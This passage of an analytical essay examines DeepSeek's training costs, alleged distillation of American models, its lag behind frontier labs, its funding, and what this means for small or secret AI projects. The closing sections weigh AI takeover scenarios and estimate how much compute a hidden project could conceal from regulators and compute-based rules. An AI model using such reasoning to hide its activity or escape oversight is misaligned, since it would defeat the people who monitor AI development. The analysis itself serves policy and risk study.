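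The agencies most likely meant later versions. DeepSeek released updates under the names V3 and R1 during 2025, and it could have trained those on the newer American models. The agencies' list of skills also suggests this, because it includes legal work, creative writing and "agentic functions", and the original R1 could not use tools. The advisory may therefore be right about DeepSeek's conduct but give little information about the original models, which unsettled the markets. Its remaining claim about the original V3 and R1 is that an organised campaign was under way by late 2024. This agrees with the Microsoft report, but the agencies published no evidence for it.

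NSA, CISA and FBI also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of data that DeepSeek got through distillation. The figure does exclude that cost, along with the cost of all other data. At GPT-4o's late-2024 price of $10 per million output tokens, as much text as R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples contain would have cost about $43,000, less than 1% of the total. If 1% of V3's pre-training text had come from GPT-4o, it would have cost around $1.5 million and raised the total by about a quarter. DeepSeek would have saved more on research, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model that wrote the answers. That saving would lower DeepSeek's development cost without making the figure for the final run false.

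In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The finding covers Chinese developers as a group and does not quantify how much of their progress depends on extraction.

### Replies and other explanations

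None of the three labs Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek's statements to the *Nature* referees therefore remain its most substantial public reply, and they predate all the 2026 accusations.

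China's commerce ministry has answered instead, saying that the American charges had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin reported in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times. American developers also face lawsuits from writers and artists over their own training data, as CyberScoop points out in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. That bears on whether the complaint is fair, but not on how much DeepSeek gained.

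Some analysts credit efficiency. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said that Chinese labs had found ways to cut the cost of attention by a factor of about ten. In his view, they did so because they had less computing power, while American labs at first just used more chips. But he was talking about recent models, and cheaper attention is a better explanation for lower training or running costs than for what a model knows.

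Distillation could have contributed to V3 alongside efficient engineering. Because of its design, V3 needed a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's arithmetic per token, whatever text it was trained on. Distillation could have made that text more useful, so that V3 learned more from each GPU-hour. Just Security may be right to conclude that China's gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but the engineering accounts for most of the low cost and is the part that outsiders have been able to test.

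### What depends on the answer

If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they can get close to the leading labs but will struggle to pass them. A model that learns by imitation has no examples of anything its teacher can't do, and the copying can't start until the teacher is available. A lab can loosen this limit by fine-tuning on copied answers and then improving the model through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, as DeepSeek did with its own examples. But the lab's low costs would still depend on another lab having paid to develop the teacher.

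Heavy dependence would also give the leading labs some control. They can hide reasoning, check customers' identities or keep their best models off the market for longer. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that companies that build on distillation will find their models less reliable as detection improves (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). So far the resellers have adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But in October Anthropic reported that, in early results, new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes.

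If that holds and other American companies manage the same, the next few model generations will be a rough test of how much other labs depended on Claude and GPT. Those that did should fall further behind, although they could make up some of the loss by distilling one another's models, which CNAS expects them to do.

If the dependence was small, restricting access will achieve little. A follower's progress would be limited mainly by its chips, its researchers and what it can learn from published work, and with enough of these it could overtake the leaders. The evidence on R1's mathematical reasoning fits this case better, since most of that ability appeared before DeepSeek added any examples it could have copied. How much the general abilities of V3 and R1 depended on the leading labs is still an open question. For DeepSeek's 2026 models, the alleged traffic is large enough to make heavy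 dependence a real possibility.

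## What it cost to stay close after R1

According to Amodei, DeepSeek released R1 when a little reinforcement learning produced an unusually large improvement. A lab could do well then and fall behind once the easy gains were gone. DeepSeek's later models are therefore a second test of whether a lean lab can stay near the frontier on low spending. The company had no outside investors for the first 17 months after R1.

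DeepSeek stayed fairly close on most measures. V4, released in April 2026, was three to eight months behind the best American models, depending on who measured, and its final training run was probably still cheap. But DeepSeek lost its lead among Chinese developers, and between June and October 2026 it raised about $23 billion, mainly to pay for computing power.

### From V3.1 to V4

For more than a year DeepSeek kept improving its existing network. V3.1, from August 2025, and V3.2, from later that year, were further-trained versions of V3 with the same 671 billion parameters. V3.1 trailed its contemporary GPT-5 in the US government's tests. By November DeepSeek was also behind another Chinese company, Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 Thinking NIST judged the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

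V4 was a new design in two sizes, Flash and Pro. DeepSeek's report on the preview versions, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the active parameters and training tokens of each, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token works here too. For V4 Pro:

6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| | V3 | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
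| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Pre-training cost at V3's chip speed and $2 an hour | $5.3 million | $4.0 million | $15.7 million |

The dollar figures for V4 are rough calculations, not disclosed costs. They assume that DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as they had for V3, and they leave out post-training. But even if V4 Pro's training run cost three times the calculated amount, that would be about an eighth of the $390 million that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5, a model from a year earlier.

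V4 Flash shows how far training costs had fallen. DeepSeek reports that Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, although it has about a third as many active parameters and needed only three-quarters of the arithmetic used in V3's original pre-training. DeepSeek could have settled for a better model at less than the $5.576 million it reported for V3, but it also trained V4 Pro, which took almost four times as much arithmetic as Flash.

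Much of the new engineering went into handling long texts. V4 uses two kinds of attention. One merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, then looks up only the entries that seem relevant. The other merges far more tokens into each entry but uses all the entries. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic as V3.2 for each new token and a tenth as much cache. This saves money mainly when people use the model, and probably in reinforcement learning too.

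Post-training became more elaborate. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, first on examples and then with GRPO. To combine them, it had a single model write answers and compared the probability this model gave each token, *p*, with the probability a specialist would have given it, *q*. Training then reduced the sum, over all possible tokens, of

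p × log(p ÷ q)

which is large when the model favours tokens that the specialist thinks unlikely. This is distillation, but from DeepSeek's own models. The specialists' training is another cost that the table leaves out.

### How far behind V4 was

On standard reasoning tests, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded from these results that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

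NIST put the lag at about eight months, which made V4 Pro roughly equal to GPT-5. Its evaluators at CAISI borrowed a method from school testing, where examiners have to work out how good the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated ability by fitting the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields, and converted it into points. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

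| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Overall ability in points | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

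These ratings imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The pattern is much the same as with R1. V4 Pro was level with the leaders on exam questions, and even ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics, but well behind in long practical work. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public. V4 may have done worse on them because DeepSeek had tuned it to familiar tests or because it was weaker at unfamiliar work, and the scores don't show which. The eight-month gap also depends on weighting all fields equally. For a user who cared only about mathematics, V4 Pro was hardly behind.

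The estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute fell between DeepSeek's and NIST's. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the institute's finding that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Both figures cover only cyber skills, measured with 70 tests of narrow abilities, and the gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks. V4 Pro's results fell between those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so its gap was probably near the long end of the four-to-seven-month range.

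### A crowded field

NIST rated V4 Pro the best Chinese model it had tested, but DeepSeek's return to the lead did not last. When DeepSeek released the official version on 13 August, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described it as an attempt to regain ground against Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance. By then, the cheaper V4 Flash had beaten the April preview of Pro in several independent tests, which suggests that DeepSeek was still improving its training methods quickly.

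DeepSeek's models had become competitive on price again after V3.1. V4 Pro, at $3.48 per million output tokens, cost less than the nearest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of the seven benchmarks NIST compared. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. In August, though, DeepSeek announced higher prices for both V4 models, with separate rates for busy and quiet hours. It probably charges more at busy hours because its servers are full then.

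DeepSeek replaced Flash on 17 September with V4.1 Flash, which had an entirely new architecture, according to 凤凰网's *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026). DeepSeek said that an update a month later finished tasks faster and with shorter answers, in posts quoted by Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). In late October, three names for a future V5 appeared in the company's public code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026). The names were placeholders, so they showed only that DeepSeek was preparing for the model.

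### The lag in days

Different tests give different lags, so it helps to use one scale for the whole period. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He counted back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a closed model on public sale had reached the same score.

R1 was 130 days behind by this count. That goes back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI announced o1. The table sets his figures beside the others:

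| Model | Lag | Measured by | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 130 days | Raschka | General ability |
| Leading open models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber |
| V4 Pro (April 2026) | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek | Reasoning |
| V4 Pro (April 2026) | about 8 months | NIST | Five fields |
| V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (2026) | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber |
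| Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI | General ability |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days | Raschka | General ability |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days | Raschka | General ability |

Epoch AI based its four-month average on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. It agrees well with Raschka's figures.

The table shows no sign that the lag grew after R1, and it shrank where the same people measured it twice. But the shortest lags are Moonshot's. DeepSeek led the open models in January 2025, and by the end of 2026 it was one of several strong developers.

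An open model also looks closest to the frontier on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had come out in the meantime. The gap in points can change even faster. In late October K3.1 Pro was fourth on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, three points below the leader (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). By early December the gap was 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*).

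Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. All the lags in the table, except perhaps DeepSeek's own, compare released models. The lag between DeepSeek's internal models and those of OpenAI or Anthropic could be longer or shorter.

### The money

DeepSeek took no outside capital until June 2026. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, that month at a valuation above $50 billion, which made it China's most valuable AI start-up. Two months earlier, the amount under discussion had been at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion.

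The terms suited Liang. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that investors put their money into a partnership he manages, with no voting rights and no right to sell for five years. Only China's state AI fund invested directly and kept its votes. Liang, the founder, supplied about 20 billion yuan himself, roughly two-fifths of the round. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

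DeepSeek raised a larger round in October. It had sought another 50 billion yuan, but demand rose after it released its latest model, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the final amount at nearly $16 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that company records published in November listed China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors.

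Computing power was the main priority of this second round, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). DeepSeek was building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. An industry analyst quoted in the article believed that its models in training had already passed 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. The company, which had about 150 staff in early 2025, also aimed to at least double staffing across its departments, including the data-centre and AI-agent teams. It was also hiring engineers to design its own AI chip, which could make it less dependent on Nvidia and Huawei.

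None of this was for a training run like V4's. At V3's speed, V4 Pro's pre-training would take about 7.9 million GPU-hours. The fleet of 20,000 chips described in the leaked transcript of Liang's May meeting could do that in 16 days. Experiments would take several times as much computing. At the ratios Denain and Wu found for other developers, the research computing behind the two V4 models would cost very roughly $90 million to $210 million, which is much more than the $5.576 million reported for V3's training but a small part of the $7.4 billion.

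The billions make sense only if they cover both serving customers and preparing for something larger. DeepSeek's revenue was running at nearly $500 million a year in July, according to The Information. Spending all of that on chips at $2 an hour each would rent about 28,500 of them for a year and leave nothing for salaries.

In 2024 Liang said that chips were the problem and money was not. The two funding rounds don't quite contradict him, because money cannot buy the chips that the United States forbids Nvidia to sell, but it can pay for a data centre, Chinese chips and engineers to design new ones. Need was not the only motive. Liang could sell shares at five times the price floated two months earlier and keep control, which was a good reason to sell some even if he was not short of cash. Still, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026)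 reported that Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks. He evidently did not think High-Flyer's profits would be enough to get there.

DeepSeek released V4 in April, two months before its first funding round closed, so the lab had come within three to eight months of the frontier on its own resources. The October funding is too recent to have contributed much to any model released so far.

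### Moonshot

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, took the same route with a bigger network. Its Kimi K2.5 had a trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, presented in July 2026, had 2.8 trillion. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought K3 could cut the American lead to weeks. Raschka's figure is longer, at 95 days. In a joint British and American test of cyber skills, K3 performed well below the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

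Moonshot had no hedge fund behind it, so it needed investors sooner than DeepSeek did. It raised $700 million in January 2026 alone, at a valuation of $10 billion (Fortune, 2026). In April, China's economic planners told it not to accept American capital without permission, which narrowed its choice of investors as its models were growing.

Moonshot also ran short of computing power, and three days after presenting K3 it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the weights made commercial sense in that position because other companies could run the model on their own chips. Open weights let a lab with few chips reach many users, but the lab still has to own or rent the hardware for its experiments.

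The two Chinese developers that came closest to the frontier both ended up with models of more than a trillion parameters, large investors and too few chips. Neither looked much like the cheap operation people had imagined in January 2025.

### Does a Chinese model cost a tenth as much?

The idea that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as American ones has a real basis, but a narrow one. The New York Times explainer published by The Star supports it, but only for V3's final training run beside Meta's. Other pairs give very different answers:

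| Kind of cost | Chinese developer | American developer | Chinese cost as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, in GPU-hours | V3: 2.79 million | Llama 3.1 405B: 30.84 million | 9% |
| Final run, in GPU-hours | V3: 2.79 million | gpt-oss-120b: 2.1 million | 133% |
| Final run, in dollars (estimated) | V4 Pro: $16 million | Grok 4: $490 million | 3% |
| All research computing in about a year | Z.ai: $216 million | OpenAI: $5 billion | 4% |

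The V4 Pro figure covers only pre-training, while Grok 4's covers everything, so the true share in that row is higher than 3%. The table also compares models of unequal ability. Grok 4 was among the best models of its day, while V4 Pro reached the level of GPT-5, released the previous August, and a model that follows the frontier should be cheaper to train.

A tenth is therefore a fair figure for V3 compared with the Llama model of the same year. The figure does not apply to training in China generally, and nobody has shown that it holds for development cost or company spending.

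### Amodei's predictions and the record

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that companies spend the savings from cheaper training on larger runs because a better model is worth so much. He also expected the leading companies to need millions of chips within two or three years, and thought export controls could keep Chinese companies from getting that many.

The claim about savings has held up well, even for DeepSeek. The company trained V4 Pro even though the much cheaper Flash already improved on V3.2, and then sought money from investors to train larger models.

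The evidence on chips points the same way but is thinner. The leaked transcript puts DeepSeek's fleet at about a tenth the size of the American leaders', and the cluster SpaceXAI and Cursor were using to train their model was some 50 times as large as DeepSeek's fleet. There is no reliable ratio for early 2025, so it is hard to be sure that the gap grew, but DeepSeek's and Moonshot's behaviour suggests that it hurt them.

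But Amodei also expected fewer companies to keep up once the cheap gains from reinforcement learning had run out, and that has not happened. American companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single training runs, and the best open models stayed a few months behind. SemiAnalysis had also expected the gap to widen, but has since published a comparison showing that open models used to be much further behind. On a scale where the best model of the period scores 100, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in 2023, while the already ageing GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

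More money doesn't guarantee a shorter lag, either. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, but its open model Ergo, released in December 2026, was 175 days behind by Raschka's count. Amazon may not have been aiming for the frontier, since it promotes Ergo for its low price. Even so, the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months.

Several things could explain a short lag on far fewer chips. Methods spread quickly through published papers, and each year's improvements make last year's ability cheaper to reproduce. The American allegations of distillation, if true, would also explain part of it. But a lag measured in months may understate the gap. If the leaders improve faster than before, a follower can stay four months behind while the gap in ability grows. NIST's ratings suggest this, since an eight-month lag in 2026 meant odds of success more than ten times lower.

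The short lag is good evidence that a well-funded follower can stay close for two years despite a large disadvantage in chips. It is much weaker evidence that this can be done cheaply, because the companies that kept the lag short were raising more money each time. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, treats the long-term outcome as depending more on economics than on ability, since investment ultimately depends on revenue. It also suggests that closed labs could pull ahead in some kinds of work by training directly on user feedback. At its present revenue, DeepSeek will need patient investors for some time.

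## What the episode shows about small and hidden projects

In some scenarios of sudden AI takeover, a small team builds a system that overtakes everyone else's before anyone can react. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the version associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In that version, the system improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using so little computing power that it could run in a basement. The usual objection is that training the most capable models takes vast computing power, which few companies can afford and nobody could easily hide.

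V3 weakens the objection for a well-funded lab that wants to follow the leaders a few months behind. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote that designs like theirs were "leveling the playing field for smaller teams", but V3 is much weaker evidence that a small group could overtake the leaders.

### Four kinds of small project

DeepSeek was a lean lab, with about 150 staff, but it had a rich owner. Its chips were probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and developing V3 probably cost tens of millions.

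A start-up with a few million dollars could not have developed V3. It might have been able to pay for the final training run, but not for the experiments that led to it. Now that DeepSeek has published the design, such a start-up could try to repeat the run, but it has little reason to when it can download the finished model for free.

University groups usually have even less money. They work with a few chips, or a few hundred, and nearly always start from a model that a company has trained.

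A secret project can have any budget, even a government's, as long as outsiders don't notice the spending. DeepSeek, however, worked in the open. It published its methods, sold access to its models and set off a price war in May 2024. The investors who panicked in January 2025 had overlooked it, but Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek for more than a year as probably the most capable developer in China.

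### What cheaper training does for large and small budgets

V3 was cheap partly because training gets cheaper every year for everyone. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this helps small developers without necessarily letting them catch up. They write a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute:

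performance = f(budget)

As chips get cheaper and algorithms need less arithmetic, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. This is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. There is also a performance effect, which is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model.

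In Amodei's illustrative curve, every tenfold increase in budget adds 20 percentage points on coding tasks. The table uses this curve to show how the two effects combine, comparing a project that spends $1 million on training with one that spends $100 million.

| | Score with $1 million | Score with $100 million | Cost of a 60% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 60% | $100 million |
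| After a tenfold gain in efficiency | 40% | 80% | $10 million |
| After a second tenfold gain | 60% | 100% | $1 million |
| After a third tenfold gain | 80% | 100% | $100,000 |

After the first gain, a tenth of the money buys a 60% score, but the large project has reached 80%. The small project needs a second gain to get to where the large one started. The gap stays at 40 points until the large project can't improve any further, and the small one catches up only after that.

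Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits reached one in the early 2000s, when they passed 99% accuracy. Nobody knows whether the abilities that matter for a takeover have a ceiling. Even near a ceiling, a slightly better model can be worth a lot where two sides compete directly, as in trading or a court case.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how far behind a small project should be:

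lag in years = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If training efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, a project with a hundredth of the leader's budget would trail by 3.3 years. A start-up that spent $1 million on its final training run would be about four and a half years behind Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million.

DeepSeek has done much better than this formula predicts. Even if V4 Pro's training cost $47 million, three times the calculated price of its pre-training, Grok 4 cost about ten times as much. By the formula, that ratio implies a lag of about 20 months, but NIST measured a lag of eight months. The comparison is rough, because xAI may have spent less efficiently than other leading labs. Still, a good follower can evidently get much closer to the leaders than its training budget suggests.

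The formula also assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues go on to relax these simplifications. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending fastest, keep many of their algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips, all of which widens the gap. Open weights and theft narrow it by giving people models they could not have afforded to train.

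### An insight that only the small project has

The reasoning of Pilz and colleagues doesn't hold if the small project makes a discovery and keeps it secret. In the example above, a private tenfold gain would lift the $1 million project from 20% to 40% while its rival stayed at 60%. The small project would need a hundredfold gain to catch up, the same as the ratio of the budgets.

Gains of that size are very rare. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes finds one that doubles efficiency, and once in a while finds one that raises it about tenfold. A small project would need two of the tenfold improvements, and other developers would have to miss both in the meantime. Other developers already knew about mixtures of experts, so V3's elevenfold advantage over Llama 3.1 405B didn't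 depend on a secret method.

Developing a new algorithmic idea may not take much hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or V3 and estimates the computing used for the paper that introduced each one. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. Google's researchers developed the transformer on a single machine with eight older chips. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take 33 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's chips and cost about $65.

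Barnett notes that his figures leave out failed experiments and, in many cases, later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models. The hardware requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. His list is also limited as evidence for a secret breakthrough, because all the innovations whose origins he could trace were published, so large companies could use them as well as anyone.

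Large companies also tend to gain more from the best ideas. According to an earlier estimate, algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the period's main innovations and added estimates from other research. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

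Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better the more computing a developer has. In these experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a more demanding level. By extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computing needed for the large models of 2023 by a factor of about 350. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing more than small developers.

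A project with only a few chips might even discard its best idea, because a method that mainly helps large models could easily seem not to work in small tests. Sanderson and colleagues tested several known methods on small language models. Those that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, but those that mainly help large models made the small ones worse.

Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 350 depends on a long extrapolation, because the biggest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses for each token. Both studies also cover only past innovations, and a future one might help small models most. But the known record is bad for the small project, which would probably have gained less than a hundredfold at its own scale even if it had discovered something as good as the transformer.

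### What very small groups have done

Small groups did get striking results in early 2025, mostly by building on what larger developers had made. DeepSeek showed how when it released R1. It took six existing models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Two university projects were cheaper still:

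| Project | Training | Cost of that training | Result | Larger models behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | about $2,700 to $4,100 | 72.6% on AIME 2024 | Qwen 2.5 32B, V3 and R1's training models |
| s1, from Stanford and other institutions | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | about $14 | 56.7% on AIME 2024 | Qwen 2.5 32B and Google's Gemini |
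| TinyZero, from Berkeley | Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | under $30 | Learned to check and revise its answers to the puzzle | Qwen 2.5 3B |

The first two costs are calculated at $2 per GPU-hour. The calculation for DeepSeek's model uses the token counts in *DeepSeek-R1*, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, and V3's chip speed. The s1 run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. None of the figures includes experiments or researchers' time.

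A small group could have done the same thing, though DeepSeek itself isn't small. At R1's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, buying as much text as there is in the 800,000 examples would have cost about $9,400.

These prices exclude the cost of training the base models, just as R1's $294,000 excludes V3. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's pre-training. The $14 model therefore depends on a training run as large as V3's, and on Gemini, which generated the reasoning it was trained on.

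TinyZero, by contrast, was trained without worked reasoning to copy. It reproduced R1-Zero's method on a very small model, which is good evidence that the method works and is easy to use. But the model learned only one kind of puzzle, combining a few numbers to reach a target, and is not a general reasoning model.

DeepSeek also found that a small model learned to reason much better by imitating a stronger one than by discovering how to reason by itself. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning similar to R1-Zero's. The same base model scored 72.6% when it was trained on the 800,000 examples instead.

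None of these models came close to passing the leaders. On AIME, DeepSeek's distilled model scored several points below o1, and s1 scored more than 20 points below it. The models are better evidence of how quickly an ability spreads once somebody has paid to develop it. A university group or someone with bad intentions can now change a strong model's behaviour for the price of a restaurant meal.

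### How much a project could hide

V3's training cluster was small enough to conceal. An H800 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The same allowance gives these rough figures for larger groups of chips:

| | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | 2,048 | 3 megawatts |
| DeepSeek's fleet, according to the leaked 2026 transcript | equivalent to 20,000 | 30 megawatts |
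| xAI's cluster for Grok 4 | 200,000 | 300 megawatts |
| The cluster SpaceXAI and Cursor were using in 2026 | equivalent to a million H100s | up to 1,500 megawatts |

Three megawatts is about what 2,500 American homes use on average, and the machines would fit in an ordinary industrial building. The 2026 cluster needs up to 500 times as much power, or 1,500 megawatts. The real need is probably well below that, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, but even 750 megawatts is most of the output of a nuclear reactor. A site like that needs its own power lines or generators, so neighbours and utilities can notice it, and it is visible in satellite images.

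Amodei wrote that $1 billion of economic activity "can be hidden", but that $10 billion is hard to hide, let alone $100 billion. By his valuation of DeepSeek's fleet, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were worth only about $40 million. He was writing about chips smuggled into China, and his limits are his own judgement. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said the export controls were never meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but could stop it from getting a million.

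The smuggling trade suggests that his lower limit is realistic. Allen told Congress that journalists had interviewed people from eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024, and that each network gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $40,000 per chip, $100 million buys 2,500 H100s, more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. These deals got past the export controls, although reporters found out about them.

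However, a project would have to hide its experiments and staff as well as its final run. 20,000 chips is still within Amodei's limit, so a government could probably conceal a lab of DeepSeek's size. A private group would find this harder because it would have to recruit well-known researchers and explain why they had stopped publishing. If the project also distilled American models, it would leave traces in the records of the companies that developed them, which is how Anthropic says it identified DeepSeek's accounts.

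There are easier ways to have a powerful model in secret, such as stealing one or training it inside a leading lab. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model is not very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one is much harder, because its developer built it for a different cluster. Outsiders know that a leading lab has enormous data centres, but not which models it is training in them or how capable those models are. A secret project at the frontier would most likely be a large one inside such a lab.

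### Rules based on training compute

If governments can see only large clusters, they can most easily regulate large training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

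V3's pre-training used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the limit, so the presumption did not apply to it even though it roughly matched GPT-4o. V4 Pro's pre-training used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the limit, though its post-training may have taken the total above it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit on other grounds, such as how many people use it. Regulators could therefore still have included V3, but they would have had to make a case for doing so.

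A fixed limit covers less and less as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need only 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a year, almost exactly V3's figure. Lowering the limit every year would keep such models covered, but it would also cover more and more developers.

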